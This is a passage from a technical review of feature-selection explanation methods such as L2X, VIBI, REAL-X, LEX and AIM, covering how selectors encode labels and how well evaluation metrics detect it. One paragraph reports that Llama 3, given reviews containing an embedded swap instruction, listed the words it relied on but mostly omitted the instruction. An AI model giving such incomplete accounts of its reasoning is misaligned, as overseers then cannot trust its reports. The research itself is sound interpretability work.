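Chen and colleagues' "switch" dataset contained a control-flow feature, but their score could not show whether L2X had found it. Jethani and colleagues measured this directly on three artificial datasets with eleven features. In each, the sign of $X_{11}$ decides which of two rules generates the label. Rule A uses features 1 and 2, rule B uses 3 to 6, and rule C uses 7 to 10. The last column of the table gives the rate expected from randomly picking as many features as L2X did.

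| Rules in the dataset | $k$ for L2X | L2X picks $X_{11}$ | INVASE picks $X_{11}$ | Random picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 4 | 24.3% | 41.1% | 36.4% |
| A or C | 4 | 31.2% | 47.2% | 36.4% |
| B or C | 5 | 61.5% | 37.6% | 45.5% |

$X_{11}$ matters for every input, so a complete explanation would always include it. In the datasets with rule A, L2X picked it less often than random selection would have. The limit of four features only partly explains this. Rules B and C each need all four places, but rule A applies to half the inputs and needs only two, so L2X could have included $X_{11}$ half the time without dropping another relevant feature. In the dataset with rules B and C, L2X had five places, always enough for $X_{11}$ and the four other features in use, yet it left $X_{11}$ out of 38.5% of its selections.

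By Lemma 2, methods that penalize the number of features should have a rate of zero. Jethani and colleagues attribute INVASE's higher rates to incomplete training. For L2X, they point out that selecting $X_{11}$ doesn't affect the objective when $k$ is large enough to include it.

### Do these results apply to ordinary use of L2X?

In these experiments, Jethani and colleagues trained the selectors and approximators on the labels in the data, whereas L2X normally learns from a black box's outputs. The experiments therefore don't measure how faithfully L2X explains any particular classifier, but they are still relevant to encoding, which works the same way for both kinds of label. Encoding may even be easier with a black box, because a classifier's output is a fixed function of the input, while labels in real data contain errors that no selector could predict.

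The choice of $k$ matters more. For the images, Jethani and colleagues tried several values and kept the smallest one at which the approximator's accuracy was within 5% of the accuracy of a model trained on full inputs. Encoding raises the approximator's accuracy, so this rule favours a small $k$ at which the selector encodes successfully. For the digits they tried 1, 5, 15, 50, 100 and 200 pixels, and L2X met the criterion with 1 pixel. The result doesn't show how much L2X encodes when a user asks for 50 pixels. But a user who wants short explanations might well follow the same rule and get selections like these.

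Chen and colleagues' digit test is evidence against a purely arbitrary code in that setting. The black box was not trained with the selector, so it could not have learned the selector's code, yet it repeated its original prediction from the four selected patches in 95.8% of cases. This test would not detect a selector that picks "terrible" for the wrong reason, because the black box would also respond to that word.

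The EVAL-X scores have their own error. With 784 pixels, random masks keep 392 on average, with a standard deviation of 14, so EVAL-X's training almost certainly never includes an image with only one pixel kept. Qin, Amariucai and colleagues also object in *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) that training on random selections rarely reaches the optimum when there are many features. Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X on the artificial data by training a separate model for each of the 2,048 subsets of eleven features. EVAL-X gave only slightly lower scores than these models. The same check is not feasible for 784 pixels.

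INVASE's digit result suggests that this error may be substantial. Jethani and colleagues observed that INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit. If the selection never varied, it could not encode the answer, and a perfect EVAL-X would predict as well as the approximator. But EVAL-X's accuracy was 43 points lower than the approximator's, so either the small variations in INVASE's selections carried a lot of information or EVAL-X handled these masks poorly. The case against L2X is stronger because it doesn't depend on EVAL-X alone. The value of one background pixel cannot distinguish ten digits.

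### Can a selection encode and still pass?

A low EVAL-X score can reveal encoding, but a high score does not rule it out. Hsia and colleagues showed this on film reviews with a code that takes only the predicted label from the classifier. For every word in the training set, they computed how much more often it appears in reviews with one label than with the other. To explain a prediction, they returned the words in the review most typical of the predicted label. The classifier's accuracy was 92.5%. EVAL-X scored 61.5% when it saw one such word, 83.7% with ten and 92.4% with a hundred. Hsia and colleagues count a drop of more than 10% as detection, so by their standard EVAL-X failed to detect the code with ten or more words.

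They also showed that anyone with access to EVAL-X can match the classifier's accuracy with a single word, by searching the review for one that makes EVAL-X predict the desired label. Even without access, training several imitations of EVAL-X and combining their votes produced selections that escaped detection when they contained 50 or more words.

Puli and colleagues prove that a selection with the highest possible EVAL-X score does not encode. This is compatible with the one-word trick because the theorem uses a different score from Hsia and colleagues. The theorem's score is based on the logarithm of the probability that EVAL-X assigns to the correct label. Hsia and colleagues measured accuracy, which treats a probability of 0.51 the same as 0.99.

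A limit on the number of features can make that highest score unattainable, and EVAL-X may then give a higher score to a selection that encodes than to one that doesn't. Puli and colleagues show this with the features $a$, $b$ and $c$ from the ROAR example. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label equals $a$ (if $c=1$) or $b$ (if $c=0$) 90% of the time. The table gives the average log-probability of the correct label in *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Higher is better, and guessing scores −0.69.

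| Selection | Encodes? | Jointly trained approximator | EVAL-X | Accuracy of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c$, with $a$ or $b$ as appropriate | No | −0.33 | −0.33 | 90% |
| Only $a$ or $b$ as appropriate | Yes | −0.33 | −0.44 | 90% |
| Always $a$ | No | −0.61 | −0.61 | 70% |
| Always $c$ | No | −0.69 | −0.69 | 50% |

The jointly trained approximator predicts equally well with and without $c$, as Lemma 2 implies. EVAL-X gives a lower score when $c$ is missing, because $c$ could then take either value. But if the user sets $k=1$, the selection that encodes the answer still gets the best EVAL-X score available.

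Accuracy does not change when the selector drops $c$. This may explain why EVAL-X's accuracy on L2X's selections from the artificial datasets was within about a point of the approximator's, and slightly higher in two of the three datasets, even though L2X often omitted $X_{11}$. An accuracy score can fail to reveal that a control-flow feature was omitted, even though it can reveal an arbitrary code such as the single pixel.

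Puli and colleagues therefore propose STRIPE-X, which subtracts a measure of encoding from the EVAL-X score. The measure is the mutual information between the label and whether the selector picks these positions, given the values at those positions. It is zero only for selections that do not encode. They prove that, for any selection that encodes and any that doesn't, a large enough weight on this measure gives the encoding selection the lower score.

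Puli and colleagues tested both scores on images made of four patches, in which the colour on the left determines whether the upper or the lower animal picture supplies the label "cat" or "dog". Under EVAL-X, selecting the animal picture that supplies the label, without the colour, scored −0.41, better than the −0.61 for always selecting the lower picture. Under STRIPE-X, the first selection scored −0.87, worse than the −0.61 for the second. STRIPE-X requires another model to predict the selector's choices, and they warn that errors in that model can penalize selections that do not encode.

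Encoding can also occur without joint training. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3, a large language model, to judge film reviews and list all the words it had relied on. Some reviews ended with an instruction to swap the adjective describing the film with the one describing the reviewer's day. In more than 70% of cases, the model listed the adjective that described the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective did.

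### Does VIBI's penalty prevent encoding?

VIBI's penalty is a poor limit on how much of the input an explanation reveals, but it does limit the information in the mask, which is what a positional code uses. For the random masks in training,

$$I(z;y)\ \le\ I(z;x)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z)\big)\big].$$

The selector sees the label only through the input $x$, so the mask $z$ cannot carry more information about the label $y$ than about $x$. VIBI's penalty, before multiplication by $\beta$, equals $I(z;x)$ plus the divergence of the selector's average mask distribution from the reference distribution $r(z)$. This divergence is never negative, so the penalty is an upper bound on the information the mask carries about the label. If training pushes the penalty down to 0.01 nats, the positions of the selected features can carry at most 0.01 nats about the label.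 L2X, with $\beta=0$, has no such limit.

Whether the limit matters depends on $\beta$. Suppose ten digits are equally common and the selector assigns each one its own patch as a code. The mask then carries $\ln 10\approx2.30$ nats about the label. If $r(z)$ matches the selector's average choices, the penalty is also 2.30 nats. At $\beta=0.1$, the value in Bang and colleagues' main results, this lowers the objective by only 0.23. The approximator can then identify the digit with certainty instead of guessing, which raises the objective by up to 2.30. Under these assumptions, encoding the label raises the objective overall for any $\beta$ below 1, but not above it.

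With a uniform $r(z)$, the penalty would discourage every confident choice, whether or not it encodes the label. With 49 patches, a selector that always picks the same patch would have a penalty of $\ln 49\approx3.89$ nats, the same as one that uses ten patches as a code for the label. The bound also applies only to the random masks. For the final explanation, VIBI ranks the scores without noise, so even tiny differences between scores can produce selections that vary with the label.

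These limits come from the formulas, not from experiments, but Bang and colleagues' results provide an indirect check. VIBI's rationale fidelity with six patches per digit image was slightly higher at $\beta=100$ than at $\beta=0.1$. It should have fallen sharply if the fidelity at $\beta=0.1$ came mainly from encoding. Encoding therefore probably contributed little to the score at $\beta=0.1$, provided the penalty worked as the paper describes.

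Qin and colleagues found more direct evidence that VIBI can encode the answer in its choice of features. On handwritten digits, its approximator reached 72% accuracy from a single pixel in an irrelevant part of the image, with all other pixels set to zero. As with L2X, a selected black pixel can reveal its position only if black has a value other than zero.

Their other test used data in which the relevant features were known. They recorded 18 people making a fixed sequence of ten mouse movements, 2,437 times in all. In half of the recordings, they replaced the first 16 points of the last movement with straight horizontal and vertical segments, keeping the start and end points the same. A black-box model learned to recognise the altered recordings with 99.78% accuracy. VIBI then had to select four segments of four points each, exactly enough to cover the altered stretch. Its approximator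 reached 97% accuracy, but none of the selected points lay in that stretch.

The two classes differed systematically only in the altered stretch, so the values of the selected points could not have revealed the label. The approximator must have used the points' positions, or values that leaked through a softened mask. Repeating the test with strict masks and several values of $\beta$ would distinguish between these explanations and show whether a stronger penalty reduces how much the positions reveal about the label.

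## Do L2X and VIBI hold up in other researchers' comparisons?

L2X mostly holds up on text and simple images, while VIBI's results depend heavily on who ran the test. VIBI usually beat L2X in Bang and colleagues' own experiments. But when Vo and colleagues compared the two on film reviews, VIBI scored 28 percentage points lower than L2X. Vo and colleagues were proposing a competing method, AIM, which also trains a selector but adds a network that learns a weight for every word and label.

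### Ten words from three kinds of text

Vo and colleagues used three datasets, each with a different black box.

| Dataset | Task | Black box | Its test accuracy | Test texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Positive or negative film review | Bidirectional GRU, a recurrent network | 85.4% | 5,000 |
| HateXplain | Normal or hateful/offensive post | Bidirectional LSTM with a Transformer layer | 69.6% | 1,029 |
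| AG News | One of four news topics | Convolutional network | 89.7% | 1,520 |

Each method selected ten words per text. Vo and colleagues tuned the methods separately on each dataset and kept the settings with the highest post-hoc accuracy (how often the black box gives the same label when its input is only the selected words). They also tested FI, which estimates importance from sampled gradients.

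| Method | IMDB | HateXplain | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 99.62% | 92.98% | 97.92% |
| L2X | 84.80% | 75.32% | 90.13% |
| LIME | 79.00% | 80.56% | 86.64% |
| FI | 71.70% | 66.28% | 76.10% |
| VIBI | 56.80% | 67.25% | 66.58% |

AIM scores highest on all three datasets. L2X comes second on film reviews and news but scores below LIME on HateXplain. VIBI comes last on two of the datasets and scores one point above FI on the third.

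### What would guessing score?

VIBI's score on AG News is much better than its score on HateXplain, though the two numbers are similar. AG News has four topics, so always guessing the same one would match about 25% of the black box's labels if the black box used each topic equally often. VIBI's 66.58% is 55% of the way from 25% to a perfect score, and L2X's 90.13% is 87% of the way. On film reviews, where always guessing the same label would match about half of the black box's labels, L2X gets 70% of the way and VIBI only 14%.

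The baseline for HateXplain is less clear, but another test in the paper gives a hint. Vo and colleagues used LIME and FI to select the words that support each of the two labels, then checked which label the black box gave. LIME's words produced the intended label in 24.30% of cases for one label and 74.15% for the other, and FI's words did so in 41.21% and 60.35%. Each pair adds up to roughly 100%, as it would if the intended label made no difference and the black box gave one label more often than the other.

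Always giving the same label might therefore match between 60% and 74% of the black box's labels. L2X's 75.32% is barely above that range and VIBI's 67.25% is inside it, so neither score is good evidence that the method found the words that mattered.

Ten randomly chosen words would be a fairer control than a constant answer, especially for short texts. One news item printed in the paper has only 27 words, so ten words are more than a third of it, a far larger share than in a typical film review.

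### Removing the selected words

Vo and colleagues also measured the black box's confidence, using the log-odds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ of its original label. They removed the ten selected words and measured the drop, which should be large. They then kept only those ten words and again measured the drop, which should be small.

| Method | Words removed: IMDB | HateXplain | AG News | Only those words kept: IMDB | HateXplain | AG News |
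|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 7.53 | 4.98 | 7.14 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −1.09 |
| L2X | 2.92 | 2.81 | 4.36 | 2.63 | 1.15 | 0.28 |
| LIME | 2.25 | 3.18 | 1.38 | 5.74 | 1.07 | 0.60 |
| VIBI | 0.09 | 1.41 | 0.03 | 8.47 | 2.50 | 3.88 |

If the black box starts at a probability of 0.90, a log-odds drop of 2.92 takes it to 0.33. A drop of 0.09 takes it to 0.89, so removing VIBI's ten words from a film review makes almost no difference. A review of the film "Anatomie", which the black box wrongly labelled as negative, shows why. L2X's ten words include "awful", a plausible reason for the mistake. VIBI's include "anatomie" twice, "german", "native" and "ethics", none of which expresses an opinion.

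VIBI's drop of 0.03 on news is less damning than it looks, because the words it doesn't select may still reveal the topic. A report about a company's stock sales, for example, contains many business words. But L2X's drop on the same items is 4.36.

The ranking is similar for stability. Vo and colleagues compared the explanation for each text with those for 20 similar texts with the same predicted label. They divided the number of selected words that two explanations share by the number that appear in either. L2X scored 4.50% on IMDB, 3.42% on HateXplain and 6.01% on AG News, while VIBI scored 0.59%, 2.37% and 1.68%. Even the highest score is low, since two ten-word lists with one word in common would score 5.3%. But similar reviews may praise a film in different words, so a low score does not prove that a method is unstable.

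People found L2X's and LIME's words about equally informative. In a test by Vo and colleagues, thirty university students judged the sentiment of film reviews from ten selected words, with 50 reviews per method. Excluding neutral answers, they were right in 90.10% of cases with AIM, 84.13% with LIME and 83.03% with L2X. But they gave neutral answers to 19.22% of LIME's selections and only 12.22% of L2X's. If neutral answers count as misses, L2X scores higher than LIME, at about 73% against 68%. The test did not include VIBI.

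### How firm is the ranking of L2X and LIME?

LIME's lead on HateXplain is 54 of the 1,029 posts, or nearly three standard errors if the two methods' errors are independent. L2X's lead of 5.8 points on IMDB could be chance, because Vo and colleagues may have scored LIME on only about 100 reviews. LIME's scores there at the five settings they tried are all whole percentages (67, 79, 74, 69 and 70%), which would be unlikely with 5,000 reviews. With about 100, LIME's score has a standard error of about four points.

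The paper describes its results as averages over five initialisations, but this is also uncertain for the HateXplain figures. All 29 post-hoc scores it gives for L2X, VIBI and LIME on that dataset, including those from tuning, correspond to a whole number of posts. For example, L2X's 75.32% is 775 posts. An average of five runs would be a whole number only about one time in five. The scores may be medians or come from single runs, so the paper may provide little information about how much L2X and VIBI vary between training runs.

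Tuning the temperature can matter a great deal for L2X. On IMDB, L2X did best at a temperature of 0.7, but its scores at the other three temperatures were less than two points lower. On HateXplain, a temperature of 0.7 gave 55.78%, almost 20 points below the score at 0.1. LIME's score improves with the number of altered copies of each text, but Vo and colleagues stopped at 5,000 because of the computing time. LIME already took 551 minutes on IMDB, compared with 6.9 minutes to train L2X.

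Vo and colleagues changed both the black box and the dataset, so we can't tell from their results which change put LIME ahead. The black box alone can have a large effect. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) tests SHAP and LIME, though not L2X or VIBI, on several models. When the three features that LIME ranked highest were removed, LIME's fidelity score was 0.984 for a neural network, 0.875 for a random forest and 0.622 for XGBoost, another model built from decision trees.

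### Does the selection depend on k?

L2X trains a new selector for every value of $k$, whereas AIM does not need $k$ during training, and the user can take as many of its top-ranked words as they want. Vo and colleagues compared the two at three values of $k$.

| Dataset | L2X, 5 words | L2X, 10 words | L2X, 20 words | AIM, 5 words | AIM, 10 words | AIM, 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 83.42% | 84.80% | 84.14% | 99.02% | 99.62% | 99.88% |
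| HateXplain | 70.17% | 75.32% | 82.90% | 85.15% | 92.98% | 95.22% |
| AG News | 85.79% | 90.13% | 88.82% | 94.78% | 97.92% | 99.26% |

On IMDB and AG News, L2X does slightly worse with 20 words than with 10. Both drops are about one standard error, so they could be chance, but the ten extra words brought no improvement. Some of the added words were filler. On AG News, the share of stopwords and punctuation in the selection rose from 6.6% to 13.1%.

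In theory, adding words to a selection cannot reduce its information about the label, so an ideal selector never does worse on L2X's objective when $k$ increases. Post-hoc accuracy may still fall, because it depends on what the black box predicts from a text that is mostly blank.

The selected words also change with the number the selector is trained to pick. For an enthusiastic review of the dance show Riverdance, the selector trained to pick five words chose "amazing". The one trained to pick ten left it out, and the one trained to pick twenty ranked it ninth. The change was bigger for a news item about Yahoo, where only four of the ten words also appeared in the list of twenty. The missing words included "online" and "users", which had ranked second and fourth. In another film review, two of the twenty selections were padding, the filler that brings short texts up to a fixed length.

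A longer list may be right to drop a word that a shorter list includes. In the earlier XOR example, the best single feature is $X_3$, but the best pair is $X_1$ and $X_2$, and words can interact in the same way. But two separately trained selectors may also settle on different words for no good reason, and a user who sees "amazing" disappear can't tell which happened. Training two selectors with the same $k$ and comparing their lists would help, since any disagreement must come from training.

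### Why does VIBI do well in one paper and badly in another?

The choice of measure can't be the whole explanation. Bang and colleagues reported the approximator's fidelity rather than post-hoc accuracy, but the earlier *Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation* (Liang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) also used post-hoc accuracy, with ten words from IMDB reviews, and found that VIBI did slightly better than L2X.

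| Study | Black box | L2X | VIBI | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Convolutional, 90% accurate | 90.8% | Not tested | Not reported |
| Liang and colleagues | Convolutional, 88.6% accurate | 89.23% | 90.79% | 89.75% |
| Vo and colleagues | Bidirectional GRU, 85.4% accurate | 84.80% | 56.80% | 79.00% |

L2X's scores are fairly consistent across the three studies. VIBI's differ by 34 points between the two that tested it.

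The GRU may explain part of this. L2X scored 4 points lower with the GRU than with Liang and colleagues' convolutional network, LIME scored 11 points lower, and VIBI's score fell by much more. The GRU can respond to ten isolated words, since when AIM chose the words, it gave the same label as it had for the full review on 99.62% of the reviews.

Poor tuning is also an unlikely cause, at least within the range Vo and colleagues searched. They tried 18 combinations of temperature and penalty weight for VIBI on IMDB, and every score was between 55.18% and 56.80%. They did not try a temperature of 0.1 for VIBI, although they did for L2X.

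The remaining differences are in the networks and the code. Liang and colleagues gave all the methods networks of equal capacity and used an approximator with the same design as the black box. Vo and colleagues chose among VIBI's available approximators and found that an LSTM worked best on IMDB. Bang and colleagues' figures suggest that VIBI's original networks were weak on this task whatever the objective. With five words and a strict mask, their approximator matched the black box on fewer than two-thirds of reviews, with or without the penalty.

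When both objectives run on comparable networks, VIBI leads by about two points on film-review words. The 28-point gap in L2X's favour probably comes from the implementation more than from the penalty. Training VIBI's objective on the networks Vo and colleagues used for L2X, and L2X's objective on VIBI's networks, would show which matters more.

Other results in Liang and colleagues' study fit this interpretation. VIBI scored higher than L2X on handwritten 3s and 8s (98.29% against 91.38%, with 25 pixels) and on two kinds of clothing (84.10% against 77.30%, with 64 pixels). The two tied at 78% on photographs of gorillas and zebras. Twenty employees of Tencent, where most of the researchers worked, inferred the black box's label about equally well from the ten film-review words selected by VIBI (84.33%) and by L2X (83.49%).

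The same study gives reason to be cautious about low scores for competing methods, because SHAP, which is widely used, scored 50.17% on the film reviews, no better than guessing. That may reflect how the researchers ran SHAP more than the method itself, and VIBI's 56.80% in the later study could have a similar cause. Liang and colleagues were also promoting their own method, which scored 98.48%.

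### Newer results on images

*Causally-Informed Instance-Wise Feature Selection for Explaining Visual Classifiers* (Tan, 2025) compares a new selector with L2X, but not with VIBI or LIME. The new selector looks for patches that add information about the black box's output even when the rest of the image is known. The tests cover 14 pairs of classes from three image collections: five pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, five of clothing items from Fashion-MNIST and four of objects from CIFAR-10. The table gives the range of post-hoc accuracy across the pairs. Grad-CAM is an older method that uses the network's internal activations.

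| Images | Part kept | L2X | Tan's selector | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 patches | 92.8–94.0% | 94.3–95.1% | 78.6–80.2% |
| MNIST | 8 patches | 97.2–97.9% | 97.8–98.4% | 83.0–84.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 patches | 88.3–90.4% | 90.7–93.1% | 57.9–61.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 8 patches | 96.7–97.5% | 97.6–98.5% | 67.8–70.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% of pixels | 51.3–57.6% | 60.8–64.1% | 56.7–59.1% |
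| CIFAR-10 | 40% of pixels | 66.1–73.0% | 78.5–80.1% | 68.7–70.3% |

L2X scored 94.0% on 3s and 8s with four patches, close to the 95.8% that Chen and colleagues reported in 2018. Its score rose with the number of patches for all 14 pairs, so the flat results on film reviews and news don't hold for all data.

L2X does much worse on colour photographs. With 20% of the pixels, it scored 51.3% at telling birds from trucks, where guessing would score about 50%. Grad-CAM beat it on all four pairs at 20%, but these leads could be chance, because L2X's scores had standard deviations of 8 to 13 points across its five runs. With 40% of the pixels, L2X was ahead on three of the four.

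Tan's selector also did poorly on the photographs, likely in part because of the masking. Most of a digit image is already black, so setting a background patch to zero often changes nothing. But setting four-fifths of a photograph to zero removes most of the picture, and the black box never learned to classify what remains.

Tan's selector scores higher than L2X throughout, but some of the differences are less certain than the paper suggests. For T-shirts and ankle boots with four patches, Tan's selector scores 91.4% and L2X scores 88.7%, a difference Tan marks as significant at $p<0.001$. An ordinary unpaired t-test on the reported means and standard deviations, with five runs, gives a $p$ of about 0.1.

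### How much does post-hoc accuracy prove?

The problem with the photographs also affects text, because masked reviews are unlike the black box's training data too. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) develops this out-of-distribution objection at length.

An experiment in the supplement to *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods* shows how much training on masked texts can affect a test of selected words. The researchers trained one set of language models normally and another set on masked texts as well. On short film-review sentences, the two sets were about equally accurate (92.89% and 92.43%). They then measured how far a model's confidence in its label fell when they gave it only the selected words. With LIME's selections, confidence fell by 1.98 points in the normal models and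 5.92 points in the models also trained on masked texts. With selections from Anchors, a related method, it fell by 3.44 and 17.69 points.

They also searched every possible selection for the best one. With these selections, the normal models were 0.91 points *more* confident than on the full sentence, while the models trained on masked texts were 2.68 points less confident. AIM's negative log-odds figures also show a black box that is, oddly, more confident after most of the text is removed. The methods ranked in the same order on both kinds of model, so at least in this experiment, the objection casts more doubt on the size of the scores than on the ranking.

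The ranking can change on images too. Liang and colleagues trained a new network on the masked inputs and measured how often it matched the black box's original label. Using the new network barely changed L2X's and VIBI's scores on the film reviews. On the clothing images, L2X's score rose from 77.30% to 89.85% and VIBI's from 84.10% to 91.90%, but a simple gradient method overtook both, rising from 58.60% to 93.70%. As with ROAR, the new network could have learned the selector's code, so its scores may be too high, whereas the black box's may be too low.

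The scores also depend on what replaces the unselected features. Vo and colleagues tested AIM and INVASE on a table of census data, keeping three of seven features. When they replaced the other four with their averages, AIM scored 99.00% and INVASE 81.93%. When they used random noise instead, the scores fell to 86.26% and 67.90%.

Using a different criterion may not avoid the problem. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) formally defines one alternative, faithfulness correlation, which replaces random sets of features with baseline values and correlates the drop in the model's output with the total weight the explanation gave those features. This still involves running the model on altered inputs. It also requires a weight for every feature, whereas L2X and VIBI return only a set of features.

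Post-hoc accuracy also favours methods that train on what it measures. AIM runs the black box on masked texts during training and learns from its outputs, which L2X and VIBI never do. When Vo and colleagues trained only AIM's selector, without the part that learns from those outputs, its score on IMDB fell from 99.62% to 80.71%, below L2X's 84.80%. That part was not enough by itself either, scoring only 61.66% when trained on random masks without the selector. In the 2021 supplement, the researchers also report that a learned selector did far worse in early experiments than a search that optimized each explanation directly against the model, but they give no figures and left learned selectors out of the main comparison.

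AIM's near-perfect score is weak evidence that it finds the words behind a prediction. Vo and colleagues also had AIM pick ten words for each label in turn, whatever the black box had predicted. Given the words picked for "negative", the black box predicted "negative" for 98.09% of the film reviews, and given the words picked for "positive", it predicted "positive" for 98.96%. AIM could therefore find ten words that produced either prediction for at least 97% of the reviews, and the two lists had almost no words in common. Whichever label the black box had originally predicted for these reviews, one of the lists would have passed the post-hoc test, even if the original prediction had depended on entirely different words in the full review.

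## Which changes make the selections more faithful?

Later methods keep L2X's selector but change how training scores its selections. Some address encoding, and others address the unnatural inputs that zeroing creates, selections that miss what the black box uses, or the need to fix $k$ in advance.

| Method | What judges a selection during training | What replaces the unselected features | Does training test the features left out? |
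|---|---|---|---|
| L2X, VIBI | An approximator trained with the selector | Zeros | No |
| REAL-X | An approximator trained on random masks | Zeros | No |
| LEX | A classifier that receives filled-in inputs | Random draws from a model of the data | No |
| MEED | An approximator trained with the selector | Zeros | Yes |
| DoRaR | The black box, run on a reconstructed input | Random pixel values, then a reconstruction | Yes |
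| AIM | An approximator trained with the selector, and the black box run on masked inputs | Zeros | No |

### REAL-X: training the approximator on random masks

A code is useless unless the approximator learns to read it. Jethani and colleagues therefore designed REAL-X so that the approximator never trains on the selector's masks. Instead, its weights $\theta$ maximize the same objective as EVAL-X's, on inputs masked by fair coin flips. The selector's weights $\phi$ have a separate objective:

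$$\max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\log q_{\theta}(y\mid m(x,s))-\lambda\lVert s\rVert_0\big],\qquad s_i\sim\text{Bernoulli}(f_{\phi}(x)_i).$$

Here $q_\theta$ is the approximator's output, $m(x,s)$ is the input under the mask $s$, $f_\phi(x)_i$ is the probability of keeping feature $i$, $\lVert s\rVert_0$ is the number of features kept, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each feature kept. This penalty replaces L2X's fixed $k$, so the number of selected features can vary between inputs.

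In the earlier two-feature example, this approximator outputs 0.5 for $X_1=+1$, just as EVAL-X does, so the code gains the selector nothing.

On the three artificial datasets with eleven features, REAL-X selected the control-flow feature $X_{11}$ for every input. It found more of the relevant features than INVASE, the jointly trained method with a similar penalty, but it also selected more irrelevant ones.

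| Rules in the dataset | Relevant features found, REAL-X | Relevant features found, INVASE | Selected features that are irrelevant, REAL-X | Selected features that are irrelevant, INVASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 98.4% | 80.6% | 10.7% | 1.3% |
| A or C | 96.7% | 80.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| B or C | 93.5% | 86.3% | 2.6% | 1.1% |

Jethani and colleagues attribute the false selections to the approximator having to predict well from random subsets of features. For a user who wants to know everything a prediction depends on, a few extra features are a smaller problem than a missing one.

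On handwritten digits, REAL-X's approximator reached 93.8% accuracy. EVAL-X reached 86.7% from the same pixels, compared with 11.4% from the pixels L2X selected. BASE-X, which uses REAL-X's penalty and optimizer but trains jointly, reached 56.9%, so the separate training probably accounts for most of the improvement. Radiologists also ranked REAL-X's chest X-ray selections first.

### Does EVAL-X favour REAL-X?

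REAL-X trains its selector against an approximator that has the same objective as EVAL-X, the network that scores the selections. If both networks make the same mistakes on small selections, the selector can exploit those mistakes without lowering its EVAL-X score.

Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X on the artificial data by also scoring each method with a separate model for every subset of features. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. REAL-X scored 0.798, 0.807 and 0.876, against 0.773, 0.788 and 0.870 for the best jointly trained method on each dataset. Its lead was about the same as under EVAL-X on two datasets and larger on the third, so EVAL-X did not create REAL-X's advantage on this data.

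This check is not feasible on the digit images, but the seven-point gap there between REAL-X's own approximator and EVAL-X suggests that the selector learned to choose pixels that suit one network.

A high penalty per feature can also reintroduce encoding. In Puli and colleagues' example, $c$ decides whether the label usually copies $a$ or $b$. With a perfect random-mask approximator, adding $c$ to the selection raises the average log-probability by about 0.12 nats. If the penalty per feature is more than that but less than 0.25 nats, the best selector picks only $a$ or $b$ and omits $c$. Separate training removes arbitrary codes, but it doesn't guarantee that the selection includes every feature that mattered.

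Qin and colleagues also object that REAL-X finds features that matter for its own approximator's predictions, not for those of the model a user wants explained. This is true in Jethani and colleagues' experiments, because they trained the approximator on the labels in the data. Training it on a black box's outputs instead would make it imitate that model, but it would still be only an approximation.

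### LEX: filling in the missing features

REAL-X still gives its approximator inputs full of zeros. Senetaire and colleagues question this choice in LEX ("latent variable as explanation"), a framework that treats the mask $z$ as an unobserved variable. A selector gives each mask a probability $p_\gamma(z\mid x)$, and the model's prediction averages over masks and over ways of filling the gaps:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p_\gamma(z\mid x)\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x\sim p(\tilde x\mid x,z)}\big[p_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)\big].$$

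The filled-in input $\tilde x$ keeps the selected features of $x$ and draws the others from an *imputation* model. Training maximizes $\log p(y\mid x)$, with a limit or penalty on the size of the mask.

With an ideal imputation model, the average over $\tilde x$ is the classifier's average output over all inputs that share the selected values. L2X's approximator has to learn this average for every possible subset, and filling the unselected features with zeros makes that harder. Senetaire and colleagues cite a 2021 result that the best predictor under constant filling is discontinuous, and neural networks approximate discontinuous functions poorly. The constant can also be a real feature value, such as black in a digit image.

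Filling in the unselected features also hides the mask, which shows which features were selected. In the two-feature example, if a random $+1$ or $-1$ replaces the zero, all four combinations become equally likely under both labels, and the predictor can only guess. But a selector can still encode some information about the label in the values it keeps. With the earlier selector that keeps a $+1$ whenever it can (and the first feature if both values match), the filled-in inputs still carry 0.16 bits about the label, because an input whose values differ can never turn into $(-1,-1)$.

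Senetaire and colleagues compared random filling with zeros on the same three kinds of artificial data that Jethani and colleagues used. The features in these data are independent draws from a normal distribution, so new draws from it are a perfect imputation. Once the number of selected features was close to the number needed, random filling generally found the relevant features better than either joint training or REAL-X-style training with zeros, and it also selected the control-flow feature. With fewer selected features the advantage was less clear, and on one dataset the results varied a lot between runs.

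They then built a harder test from images. Each input shows a handwritten digit and an item of clothing side by side in random order, and the label is the digit. Any selected pixel in the clothing panel is an error. The imputation model was a mixture of simple pixel distributions fitted to the data. When the selector kept about 10% of the pixels, roughly the share that a digit occupies, it chose fewer clothing pixels with random filling than with zeros, whether or not it used REAL-X's random-mask training. LIME and SHAP also made more errors than the selector with random filling.

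This test showed that the filling constant has a large effect on the selections in REAL-X-style training, a weakness that Jethani and colleagues' experiments had not shown. With a constant of −1, the selector chose pixels in the shape of the target digit in *both* panels. Black pixels have the value 0, so a selected black pixel is brighter than an unselected one, and a digit-shaped selection looks like a digit. A network trained on random masks can apparently recognise that shape without having trained with the selector. Jethani and colleagues recommend a constant outside the range of the data, but Senetaire and colleagues found that such constants made the selections much worse on the artificial datasets.

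On photographs of faces, where the task was to detect a smile and the correct region was a box around the mouth, random filling did no better than filling with a constant. This may be because, for the photographs, Senetaire and colleagues trained the classifier first and held it fixed while the selector learned. Even with constant filling, the two could not develop a joint code, which is the fault that random filling is meant to repair.

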